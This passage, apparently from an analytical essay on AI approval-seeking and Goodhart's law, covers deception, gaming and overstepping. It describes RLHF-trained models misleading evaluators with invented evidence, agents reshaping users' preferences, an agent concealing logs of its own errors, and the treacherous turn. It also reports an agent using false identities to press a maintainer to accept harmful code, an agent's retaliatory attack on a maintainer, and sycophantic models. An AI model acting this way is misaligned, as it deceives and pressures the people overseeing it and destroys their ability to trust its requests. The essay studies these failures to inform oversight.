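| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 2.4 → 1.5 |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 3.4 → 2.1 |

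The last column assumes that evaluators approved every correct output, so the real weights were lower. Correctness barely changed. With the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. If about half of the answers were still correct, the evaluators must have approved wrong answers more often than right ones, so their approval was evidence that an answer was wrong.

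The trained model's wrong answers were more consistent than the original model's and came with more convincing evidence. It invented statistics and quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its programs were harder to read, so the students evaluating them relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

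The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives a reason why invented evidence wins approval. People can't tell an answer with real sources from one that only looks sourced unless someone checks, and most companies that collect preferences skip this check because it is expensive.

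### What the model could not read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they couldn't tell whether an answer was correct. Under these conditions, the model couldn't learn to answer correctly. In the rerun, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

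Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model, the full passages and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it fell from about 52% to 50%. When they removed the restored text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. This doesn't quite fit their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original result. But the original fall was only about two points, and it seems more important that accuracy rose substantially only when the model could read the full passage.

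In programming, the software cut off roughly a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They said many training systems cut off long texts, and they had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. This is reasonable to study and close to the situation Lang and colleagues analysed. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction.

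The experiment is therefore good evidence about the narrower case where neither the model nor its judge can see what would settle a question, so the model can improve only its argument. When the model could read the passage, learning the right answer was apparently an easier way to earn reward. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, though, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. They accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that commercial systems trained on users' feedback have already done so. They question how much this happens with paid raters, which most RLHF uses.

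### How persuasive agents have become

Wen's models were small and had one short argument to win someone over. Current systems are much better at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems competed against ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000.

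The systems were also more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate their own money to Save the Children. This shows how strongly the systems can influence people, but not that they misled anyone, since donors may well endorse their gifts on reflection.

The advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, since after coaching the human experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. An agent that can find forty relevant facts in a second could inform a department head better than any colleague could. But it could also choose only the facts that favour deletion, and she would have trouble checking them all in the time she has.

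### When the agent changes what someone wants

So far, the head's wishes have stayed the same, and she could in principle look back and see that the agent had misled her. But suppose the agent spends the spring praising tidy drives and sending her charts of free space, and by June she cares much less about the company's history. She then approves a deletion that she would have refused in January. She has all the facts, is well rested and is free to refuse, so her approval meets every condition in the definition of merit. But the definition doesn't settle whether her January or June preferences should count.

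Suppose a deletion frees 2 units of space and destroys 1 unit of history. Its value to her is twice the weight she gives to space, minus the weight she gives to history.

| Preferences used as the standard | Weight on space | Weight on history | Value of the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers in January | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Hers in June, after the agent's campaign | 2 | 1 | +3 |
| Those she would have had in June without the agent | 1.5 | 2.5 | +0.5 |

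If the agent is judged by her preferences in June, it can make almost any deletion acceptable by making her want it, and it would do best to give her wishes that are easy to satisfy. It can't manipulate her preferences in January, but those are out of date. People also change without being manipulated, and Carroll and colleagues point out that many of these changes are good, as when a news service leaves its readers better informed. In the table, the January standard forbids a deletion that she would have come to want anyway.

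The third standard tries to separate the agent's influence from ordinary change. Carroll and colleagues describe earlier work that estimates people's "natural shifts", meaning how their preferences would have developed without a recommendation system. In related work, designers list the parts of a person that the agent should have no incentive to change, such as beliefs or moods, and specify how these would vary naturally. But the director can't observe what June would have been like without the agent. A storage salesman might have persuaded the head instead, so the natural outcome isn't always one she would endorse.

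It can also be hard to know whether the agent has changed a belief or a preference. If it truthfully tells her that storage costs have kept the company from hiring two people, she may start to care more about space. But she may have wanted enough colleagues all along and only now learned that storage costs affect hiring.

An agent has an incentive to change someone's preferences if doing so can raise its reward. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system with this incentive won't necessarily act on it. The system needs enough influence and usually time. A recommendation system can't make someone addicted in one step, but one that optimizes over many steps could gradually move a user toward addiction. The experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues rewarded success within a single answer or conversation, so they don't show a model learning to change someone's lasting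 preferences to win later approval.

### Is there a true preference to miss?

All three standards assume, perhaps wrongly, that the head has a definite set of preferences at any given time, even if the director can't find out what they are. Suppose a man buys cigarettes every morning and throws half the packet away every night. One observer might conclude that he wants to smoke and has occasional attacks of guilt, and another that he wants to quit and keeps failing. They can agree about everything he does, says and feels, and still disagree about what he wants, because they divide his behaviour into wishes and mistakes differently. If no further fact could settle which of them is right, there is no single true value for approval to depart from.

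People's choices have patterns, and one set of preferences may be correct even if it is hard to find. Perhaps a good enough theory of human error would identify it, but somebody has to decide what makes such a theory good, for example how much weight it should give to what a person says over what he does. That decision already depends on what people care about.

Another reply accepts that preferences vary with circumstances. The head could have one set for January and another for June, along with a preference between the two situations. But that preference may also change. In January she might dread becoming someone who throws away old records, and in June she might be glad she did. One could treat this as an ordinary inconsistency, like always wanting to swap an apple for an orange and an orange for an apple, which any theory of human preferences has to handle. Still, the method has to start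 from preferences inferred from particular choices, and people aren't fully consistent in those either.

A third reply is that warnings based on Goodhart's law don't depend on there being a true value. They assume one because it makes the optimizer's task easier. If optimizing an imperfect proxy does damage even when there is a definite target, there is little reason to expect less damage when there isn't one. This reply seems right about the warnings, but it doesn't help anyone who hopes to solve the problem by first finding out what people truly want.

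Goodhart's law can be restated without referring to a true value. When an agent optimizes hard for one reasonable interpretation of what someone wants, the result is often bad under other reasonable interpretations. The storage agent's spring campaign is an example, because it makes the deletion very good by the head's June preferences but leaves it bad by her January preferences.

Most bad deletions don't raise this difficulty. If the agent gets a yes to destroying the only copies of live contracts by calling them duplicates, that yes is a mistake by all three standards in the table. When the standards disagree, the director has to look at how the head came to want what she wants. The director can ask whether the head would have agreed in January to let the agent spend the spring changing her mind. People do agree to such things, for example when they take a course to learn to enjoy music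 they find dull. The agent never asked her, and by June it is too late to get an independent answer because the agent has already persuaded her.

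## What changes when the one asking has aims of its own?

So far the storage agent's only aim has been to get approval. Now suppose that it destroyed some invoices by mistake last year, and that log files recording the mistake are scattered among the old records. The agent now aims to get those logs deleted, so approval of a batch helps it only if the batch contains some of them.

This is adversarial Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide into two kinds. In *Campbell's law*, the agent already has a goal and chooses what to select for after learning the principal's measure. In the *cobra effect*, the principal gives the agent a new goal by offering a reward for the measure.

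### Campbell's law in numbers

The social scientist Donald Campbell observed that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it. Manheim and Garrabrant's model has two lines:

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X.$$

$G$ is a goal, $M$ is a measure, $R$ is the regulator (here the director) and $A$ is the agent. $X$ is the part of the director's measure that is unrelated to her goal. The agent looks for cases where its own goal multiplied by $X$ is high.

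For example, suppose $G_R$, the merit of deleting a batch, leaving the logs aside, is either 1 or −1. A dull folder label adds 2 to the head's score, an alarming label subtracts 2, and an ordinary label changes nothing. $G_A$ is 1 if the batch contains logs the agent wants gone and −1 if it doesn't. All twelve combinations of merit, label and logs are equally common, and the head approves any batch that scores above zero.

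| What the agent submits | Requests the head approves | Approved batches that are acceptable, logs aside | Approved batches that contain the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Only dull labels, to get the most yeses | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Batches with the highest $G_A \cdot X$ | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The maximum of $G_A \cdot X$ is 2. Dull batches with logs reach it, and so do alarming batches without logs, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The head refuses all the alarming batches and approves all the dull ones, so every deletion she approves destroys logs.

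An auditor who looked only at the requests would find nothing odd, since half of them contain logs, just as in the whole pool. The agent's selection doesn't favour its goal until the head makes hers. The alarming batches also make her look vigilant, because she refuses half of what she sees. (This requires $X$ to average zero, a condition that Manheim and Garrabrant leave out. If dull labels outnumbered alarming ones, the requests would contain more logs than the pool.)

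### A bounty on approvals

The cobra effect takes its name from a story about colonial India, possibly untrue, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In the model, the reward adds the principal's measure to whatever the agent wanted before:

$$G_A' = G_A + M_R.$$

If the director rewards the agent for each approved deletion, the agent can fill the drives with copies of old files and then ask to delete them. The heads will rightly approve, because nobody needs the copies. The number of approvals rises, but the company gains no space. Each approval is still good evidence that the deletion has merit, but the number of approvals no longer measures what the director cares about.

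Manheim and Garrabrant call this a normal cobra effect, because the agent changes something in the world that the principal had overlooked. They also describe a non-causal kind, in which the reward only makes the agent select harder among existing cases, for example by looking for the most lenient head. Training on human feedback can have either effect. A model that didn't particularly seek approval starts to seek it because developers reward it for getting approval.

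### How the link breaks, and who breaks it

Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart describe how the link between approval and merit breaks, while adversarial Goodhart describes who breaks it and why. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial agents use the same three mechanisms, by selecting for errors (regressional), pushing the system into extreme conditions (extremal) or intervening on causes (causal). When Manheim (2018) summarized the taxonomy in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, he listed only those mechanisms as failures of a single optimizer and treated adversarial cases as interactions between agents. A false claim that a backup exists can therefore be both causal and adversarial.

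An agent trained only to get yeses can therefore do all the damage without any hostility, and customers who lose their contracts are harmed just as much. In the table, the agent that submits only dull labels reduces the evidential weight of a yes from 2 to 1, and the agent with logs to hide reduces it no further. The chatbots that learned to encourage gullible users were not hostile to them either.

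Separate aims do affect which files are wrongly deleted. An agent that only wants approvals seeks the easiest ones, and its bad deletions are spread across whatever files the head happens to overlook. The agent with logs to hide gives up half the approvals it could have had in order to destroy particular files. Rewarding something other than approval would remove the first agent's incentive, but the second would still want the logs gone.

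### Knowing the rule and choosing the moment

An adversary benefits from knowing exactly how the principal decides. Manheim's example is electricity markets that set prices with a known formula. A power plant's owner can schedule maintenance so that the formula produces prices that favor the owner. The energy company Enron did this legally.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the measure secret, as an employer might not tell staff how it evaluates them, but says this probably wouldn't work against a much more intelligent adversary. An approval rule is particularly hard to hide, because each answer to a request reveals something about it. The post also notes that an adversary can exploit extremal Goodhart, because manipulating the few cases with extreme scores is easier than manipulating them all.

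An agent's aims also affect when it chooses to ask. An agent that wants as many approvals as possible has a reason to send every doubtful request in the evening, when the reviewer is tired. One that needs only a single approval can send careful requests for months, building a record that looks excellent, and then send the request it cares about on an evening when the reviewer is tired.

Garrabrant treats the *treacherous turn* as a case of adversarial Goodhart. In this scenario, an AI system cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own ends once it is strong enough. People want a system that will always do what they want, but they can only check this while it lacks the power to do otherwise, and a system with other aims can pass that check. In the storage example, the turn might come when the director, after a faultless trial, lets the agent delete files without asking.

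Suppose the director thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent is sound, a 9% chance that it is careless and makes a bad request one time in twenty, and a 1% chance that it is waiting. After a hundred good requests, the chance that it is careless falls to about 0.06%, but the chance that it is waiting rises to 1.1%. A longer trial wouldn't lower that chance, because a waiting agent makes good requests just as reliably as a sound one.

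### A judge who knows what the prosecutor is doing

An approver is not necessarily safe just because she knows the agent is trying to get a yes out of her. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a model in which a prosecutor wants to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge is perfectly rational and considers convicting an innocent person exactly as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but the judge knows what he has chosen, and he is legally required to report the full results.

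With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone, since guilt is less likely than innocence. A perfect investigation would give the prosecutor 30 convictions in 100 cases. He gets more convictions from an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent.

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | Convict |
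| Clearing | 0 | 40 | Acquit |

When the result is incriminating, the chance of guilt is 30 in 60. That is just enough for the judge to convict, because in the model she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour. (He could avoid the tie by incriminating slightly fewer innocent people.) She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

Her beliefs are correct throughout. She is 50% sure of guilt in 60% of cases and certain of innocence in the rest, so her average belief in guilt is 30%, which must match the share of defendants who are guilty. This requirement also limits the prosecutor. If an approver says yes only when she is at least $t$ sure that a case is good, and the share of good cases is $p$, she can say yes to at most $p/t$ of all cases, which here is $0.3/0.5 = 60\%$.

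An incriminating result is 7/3 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent, so it is real evidence. But the judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she acquitted everyone. Knowing that she is being optimized against keeps her from doing worse than that, but it doesn't help her do better. The 30 innocent people she convicts would have gone free if she had ignored the investigation. The customers whose contracts are in the files are similarly exposed, because they depend on a head who may be content with even odds.

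Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor in their model could gain no more under other rules of communication, even ones that let him lie, so the requirement of honesty doesn't explain the result. The judge is protected by knowing how he produces the evidence. If she wrongly believed the investigation was infallible, he could make it incriminate everyone and she would convict all 100. A department head who reads three true facts without knowing how many the agent searched through to find them is more like this mistaken judge.

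The model also assumes that the prosecutor knows a lot. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know what share of defendants are guilty, although the judge does. If the true share were 25% and he designed his investigation for 30%, an incriminating result would leave her only 44% sure, and she would acquit everyone. In a version by Robertson, the judge experiences convicting an innocent person as a loss. If that loss were twice as large as the benefit of a correct verdict, she would need to be 75% sure, and the prosecutor could get at most 40 convictions. Robertson finds that the result depends on the prosecutor knowing precisely how loss-averse the judge is. A prosecutor with one case might have to guess, but an agent that makes requests every day can learn how sure a head needs to be.

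### Gaming the evaluator and degrading it

In the prosecutor's case the judge stays as good a reasoner as she was at the start. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, separate gaming a fixed evaluator from making the evaluator worse. They call the former the Goodhart regime and the latter the Campbell regime. (The names can mislead, since Manheim and Garrabrant's model of Campbell's law leaves the evaluator unchanged.)

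They prove their main result for the Goodhart regime. Work has many qualities, an evaluation covers only some of them, and the agent has limited effort to divide among them. If the evaluation influences the agent at all, the agent will put too little effort into the qualities the evaluation leaves out.

Suppose the storage agent divides 100 minutes between writing a clear request, which the head sees, and checking whether anyone still needs the files, which she doesn't. The two tasks matter equally, and the benefit of each grows with the square root of the time spent on it, so the best split is 50–50. If the evaluation supplies half the agent's motivation and the director's real goal supplies the other half, the agent spends 80 minutes on the request and 20 on checking. If the evaluation supplies 90%, the split is 99 to 1, and the work is worth about 23% less than at 50–50.

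Wang and Huang's proof of this needs an assumption about motives, beyond the few undeniable axioms from which they say it follows. The agent must behave as if it were maximizing a mixture of its score and the principal's own goal, which the agent with logs to hide does not do. The theorem is therefore about an agent with no separate aims, and it supports the point that such an agent can still do harm.

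If pairs of an agent's tools can interact, the number of qualities that matter grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang prove that if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. They conclude that the distortion must then keep getting worse, but this doesn't follow from their proof, and it fails in a simple case of their model where every quality matters equally and every evaluated quality carries the same reward. For the agent whose motivation is 90% evaluation, the loss is then 23% when the evaluation covers half of the qualities and 42% when it covers a tenth, but only 4% when it covers one in a thousand, because an evaluation that covers so little barely pulls the agent away from the rest of its work.

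Wang and Huang clearly say that the Campbell regime is conjecture. In it, the agent spends some of its effort on making its work harder to assess. They suggest that a weak agent has better uses for its effort, but that extra work brings a capable agent diminishing returns, so at some point it will gain more from confusing the evaluator.

Suppose an agent with $B$ hours can do work that earns a score of $\sqrt{B}$, or can spend 4 of those hours making the work obscure, which adds half a point to the score. With 9 hours, honest work scores higher, 3.0 to 2.7, but with 100 hours obscurity does, 10.3 to 10.0. The agent switches to obscurity at about 18 hours, where the real quality of the work drops from 4.25 to 3.75, and the quality doesn't get back to 4.25 until the agent has about 22 hours. Wang and Huang call such a range a *capability trap*, because making the agent more capable makes the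 outcome worse.

Wang and Huang haven't shown that agents in general would switch in this way. Their analysis also assumes that evaluation never improves as agents become more capable, although a capable agent could also explain its work better. If their conjecture is right, though, there is a second way for something like a treacherous turn to happen. Garrabrant's version involves a system that had other aims all along, whereas Wang and Huang's agent keeps the same aims and turns against the evaluator only once doing so benefits it.

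### Several agents, or one agent with several names

One evaluator may also face many agents at once. Manheim's 2018 paper describes failures that arise, with or without malice, when agents don't allow for what the others are doing. In *accidental steering*, agents together push a system past a point that none of them would reach alone. Suppose a department head can read 60 requests a day with care, and five agents each send her 15. Each agent's log shows only 15 requests, but the total of 75 overloads her. Manheim gives the real example of two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until a biology book was priced at tens of millions of dollars.

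Other failures occur when an agent manipulates the evidence. *Input spoofing* means supplying false evidence, such as fake reviews. *Input filtering* means hiding true evidence, for instance by discouraging dissatisfied customers from leaving reviews. Manheim argues that limiting how hard an agent optimizes doesn't stop other agents from exploiting it.

Spoofing is a particular danger to approvers who rely on other people's opinions. If three colleagues independently endorse a request, and each endorsement has a weight of 3, their combined weight is 27, which turns even odds into a 96% chance that the request is acceptable. If one agent writes all three endorsements and would have written them for any request, their combined weight is 1, and the odds stay even.

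In July 2026, an AI agent tried something similar on a real person. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set agents a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), one agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. It found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

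AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going out of bounds, though some agents acted this way even with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. The agent was an adversary to the maintainer in the taxonomy's sense, because it needed his approval to achieve an aim that had nothing to do with his project, although that aim came from the people who set the challenge.

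It is unclear whether the agent knew that it was dealing with real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. So an agent's stated belief that no real people are involved may be poor evidence of how it would treat a real approver.

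An agent may also try to get a refusal reversed. Anthropic (2026) describes an incident in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his decision. Such an attack gives the maintainer no information about the code. It makes refusing riskier for him and for other maintainers who hear about it, so it could make approvals weaker evidence that code is good, including approvals that the agent never asked for.

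## How can one tell which mechanism produced a given yes?

An approval looks the same in the log whether the agent found a lenient head, waited until evening, misled her or made her afraid to refuse. To find out which happened, the director has to correct one condition, ask again and see whether the answer changes.

### Asking again with one thing changed

Some answers will change even when the director repeats a request under exactly the same conditions. Suppose that half of all requests are acceptable and that the head, as in the first section, has a leniency of 0.5 and makes a fresh error each time. If the director repeated every approved request, the head would reverse about 22% of her approvals. A reversal alone therefore doesn't show that the agent did anything, so the director should compare each test with a plain repeat.

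She can test whether the agent picked an easy approver by sending the same requests, in the same words and at the same hour, to randomly chosen heads. If they uphold 50% of the approvals, when the original head would uphold 78%, the choice of head probably explains the difference. But the agent may have picked the head who knows those files best, and a random colleague may refuse only because the files are unfamiliar. The test also misses any leniency that all the heads share. It doesn't work for the Sunday shift, because a random employee may have different wishes.

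To test whether an unusual state produced the yes, one can ask the same head again at nine in the morning, when she has nothing else waiting. If she refuses more often than she would if asked again under the same conditions, her state in the evening mattered. But she may remember her first answer and stick to it to avoid looking careless. Waiting a month would help with that, but the files may matter more or less by then.

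To test whether the agent changed the head's beliefs, someone who has no stake in the deletion and hasn't seen the agent's message can write an account of what the folders contain. If the head reads it and refuses, she had a false or incomplete belief when she said yes. She may have had that belief before the agent wrote to her, so the director also needs answers from similar heads who never saw the message. If the agent changed what she wants, the facts won't bring back her earlier answer. The director can also run a version of this test after the outcome is known. *RLHS* (2025), a proposal for training on feedback given in hindsight, points out that an immediate rating depends on the person's forecast of what will happen, which the AI may have distorted. But outcomes involve luck, and a sensible deletion can look foolish after an unexpected lawsuit.

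Garrabrant's mark of causal Goodhart requires comparing cases where approval was already high with cases where someone made it high. In Meta's training data, for example, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart emoji, because users often send one as they close a pleasant conversation. Han and colleagues found that after the strongest training on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" had risen from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. Even if every extra "bye" had kept its full advantage, together they would have raised the rate of hearts by only about 2%, so most of the 28% rise in hearts must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone. To finish the test, one would compare the hearts per goodbye before and after training. A fall would suggest that the goodbye had been a sign of a pleasant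 conversation and not a cause of the heart.

The director can make the same comparison between the merit of deletions that heads approved after a plain request and the merit of those they approved after a persuasive message. An agent may save its persuasion for weak requests, which would make the second group worse from the start. The director can remove this problem by flipping a coin before each request to decide whether the agent may add a message.

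The test for adversarial Goodhart compares two copies of an agent, of which only one knows the approval rule. The informed copy is exploiting the rule if it gets worse deletions approved, but not if its deletions are no worse and it only fills in the form correctly. The uninformed copy will learn the rule from the answers it gets, so the comparison works only for the first few days. It also can't distinguish an agent with aims of its own from one that just wants approvals, since both would exploit the rule. To tell these apart, the director has to see what the agent gives up. The agent with logs to hide gave up half of the approvals it could have had. She could offer easy approvals for batches without logs and see whether the agent takes them, though an agent that recognizes the offer as a test can accept it.

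### A hundred approvals, sorted in two orders

One can run the tests for the approver, her state and her beliefs in sequence on the same approvals. In this invented example, a lenient head approved 100 deletions in the evening after reading the agent's slanted messages. The director corrects these conditions one at a time and leaves each one corrected. For simplicity, nobody makes random errors.

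| What the approval depended on | Number |
|---|---|
| None of the three conditions | 40 |
| The lenient head only | 12 |
| Her tiredness only | 8 |
| The slanted message only | 10 |
| The lenient head and her tiredness, both needed | 18 |
| Her tiredness or the message, either one enough | 12 |

The director can't see this table. She sees only how many approvals disappear at each test, and that depends on the order.

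| Order of tests | Lost with a random head | Lost when rested | Lost with independent facts | Still approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, rest, facts | 30 | 8 | 22 | 40 |
| Facts, rest, head | 12 | 38 | 10 | 40 |

Tiredness explains 8 of the approvals or 38, depending on the order of the tests. Eighteen approvals happened only because the head was both lenient and tired, so they are attributed to whichever of those two causes is tested first. For another 12, either tiredness or the message was enough, so they remain until the director has corrected both and are attributed to whichever is tested last.

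She could average over all six possible orders, which is called the Shapley value in game theory. That gives 21 to the choice of head, 23 to tiredness and 16 to the message. The average is fair in a sense, but it isn't a guide to what to fix. If she can make only one change, she should look at how many approvals each test removes when it comes first, which is 30 for a random head, 26 for rest and 10 for independent facts. These add up to 66, although there are only 60 approvals to explain, because two of the tests each remove the same 18.

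Some of the remaining 40 deletions may still be bad. All the heads may overlook the same kind of fault, even when rested and informed, and an agent that chose its requests carefully will have discovered this.

### The GPT-4o update

Flattery is a good case for trying the tests because a company has described a failure in some detail and researchers have since run many experiments. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

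OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a later account, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift.

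Approval also misled OpenAI when it decided to release the model. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reaction.

Several categories fit. If users consistently like agreement, training on their ratings will select for agreement along with quality, which is a regressional effect. The effect was partly extremal if the combined changes produced more agreement than the raters had ever seen, and causal if praise made people think better of answers whose flaws they would otherwise have noticed. Neither account contains evidence that the model had aims of its own, as an adversarial effect would require. To decide among the other three, OpenAI would have to compare versions trained with and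 without the thumbs data, and ask the same users to rate the same answers again after learning the facts. Its accounts include neither test. Even with both tests, there might be no single answer to how much the thumbs data contributed, because the changes interacted much as tiredness and leniency do in the invented example.

### How people rate flattering models

People usually approve of a flattering model more than a more critical or neutral one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with it. On average, people rated the version told to put accuracy before agreement 3.66 out of 5 for respect,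 and the most sycophantic version 4.47. But in a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing wrong answers on each version, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time and the most sycophantic one 9%.

More flattery than usual doesn't seem to win more approval, though. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in respect, satisfaction or trust between the sycophantic versions and the model with no special instructions, which already agreed with users a good deal. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. Their ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. When they increased this gap to 59 points and added more praise, people found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. *Sycophancy Through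 a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) similarly found that ratings rose from critical to mildly affirming replies, then fell for strong flattery.

This doesn't fit well with a simple extremal account of GPT-4o. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy kept rising while the true score fell, but here the human ratings fall once the flattery becomes strong. A company that kept asking real users should therefore notice the drop. A reward model trained mostly on mild flattery might not capture it, because it would have few examples of flattery strong enough to lower ratings. If that happened with GPT-4o, the users who tried the update before release should have disliked it, but OpenAI reports that they seemed to like it.

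The choice of rater matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three collections of human preferences. The gap was 10.6 percentage points among paid workers playing users, 8.6 among visitors to Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in the five-country collection. Comparing the collections is a rough version of asking someone else, but they also differed in their questions and instructions, so the raters may not explain the whole difference.

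The same data help compare found and made approval. Raters often preferred agreement when the user's claim was correct, which is reasonable. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data may still learn that agreement in general earns reward. It would then agree with false claims too, even though agreeing doesn't make them true. Ratings from live users are harder to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with signs that Claude might be undermining a user's judgement had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall, but nobody knows how those users would have rated a better reply.

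In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Most (54.6%) wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In another of their studies, people rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the neutral one for emotional support but not for information. Naveed and Fain couldn't separate agreement from a warm tone, but Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their chatbots the same instructions on tone, which makes it more likely that agreement itself has an effect.

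If people on reflection still value being understood, their yes to the conversation is genuine, but it shouldn't be counted as a yes to the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, and those with the sycophantic chatbot kept reporting that they felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful. OpenAI's first statement promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but this result suggests that three weeks may not be long enough for satisfaction to fall.

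In some cases a false belief clearly affected the rating. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) had 24 people solve machine-learning problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. One participant rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had contradicted their mistaken theory. Only 7 of the 24 could describe the difference between the chatbots in terms related to sycophancy, and some blamed themselves for asking poor questions. Overall, the less sycophantic chatbot still did better on several ratings, including perceived improvement at the task, perhaps because people can see for themselves whether a problem is being solved.

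A consistent preference for agreement, a regressional effect, probably explains much of the approval, and changed beliefs explain some of it. An experiment could measure each share more accurately by varying agreement and warmth separately, then having the same people rate the answers again after learning which were right.

### Where does power belong?

Agreement, like flattery, fits several categories. People often use it as a proxy for good reasoning, and Ben Pace applied the taxonomy to it in 2018. Someone who looks for the people who agree with him most may find people who misunderstood him or who share his training, in economics for example (regressional). Taken to an extreme, the search would favour an exact copy of himself (extremal). Yes-men will pretend to agree (adversarial), and he may start to press people to agree because he believes agreement produces good reasoning (causal).

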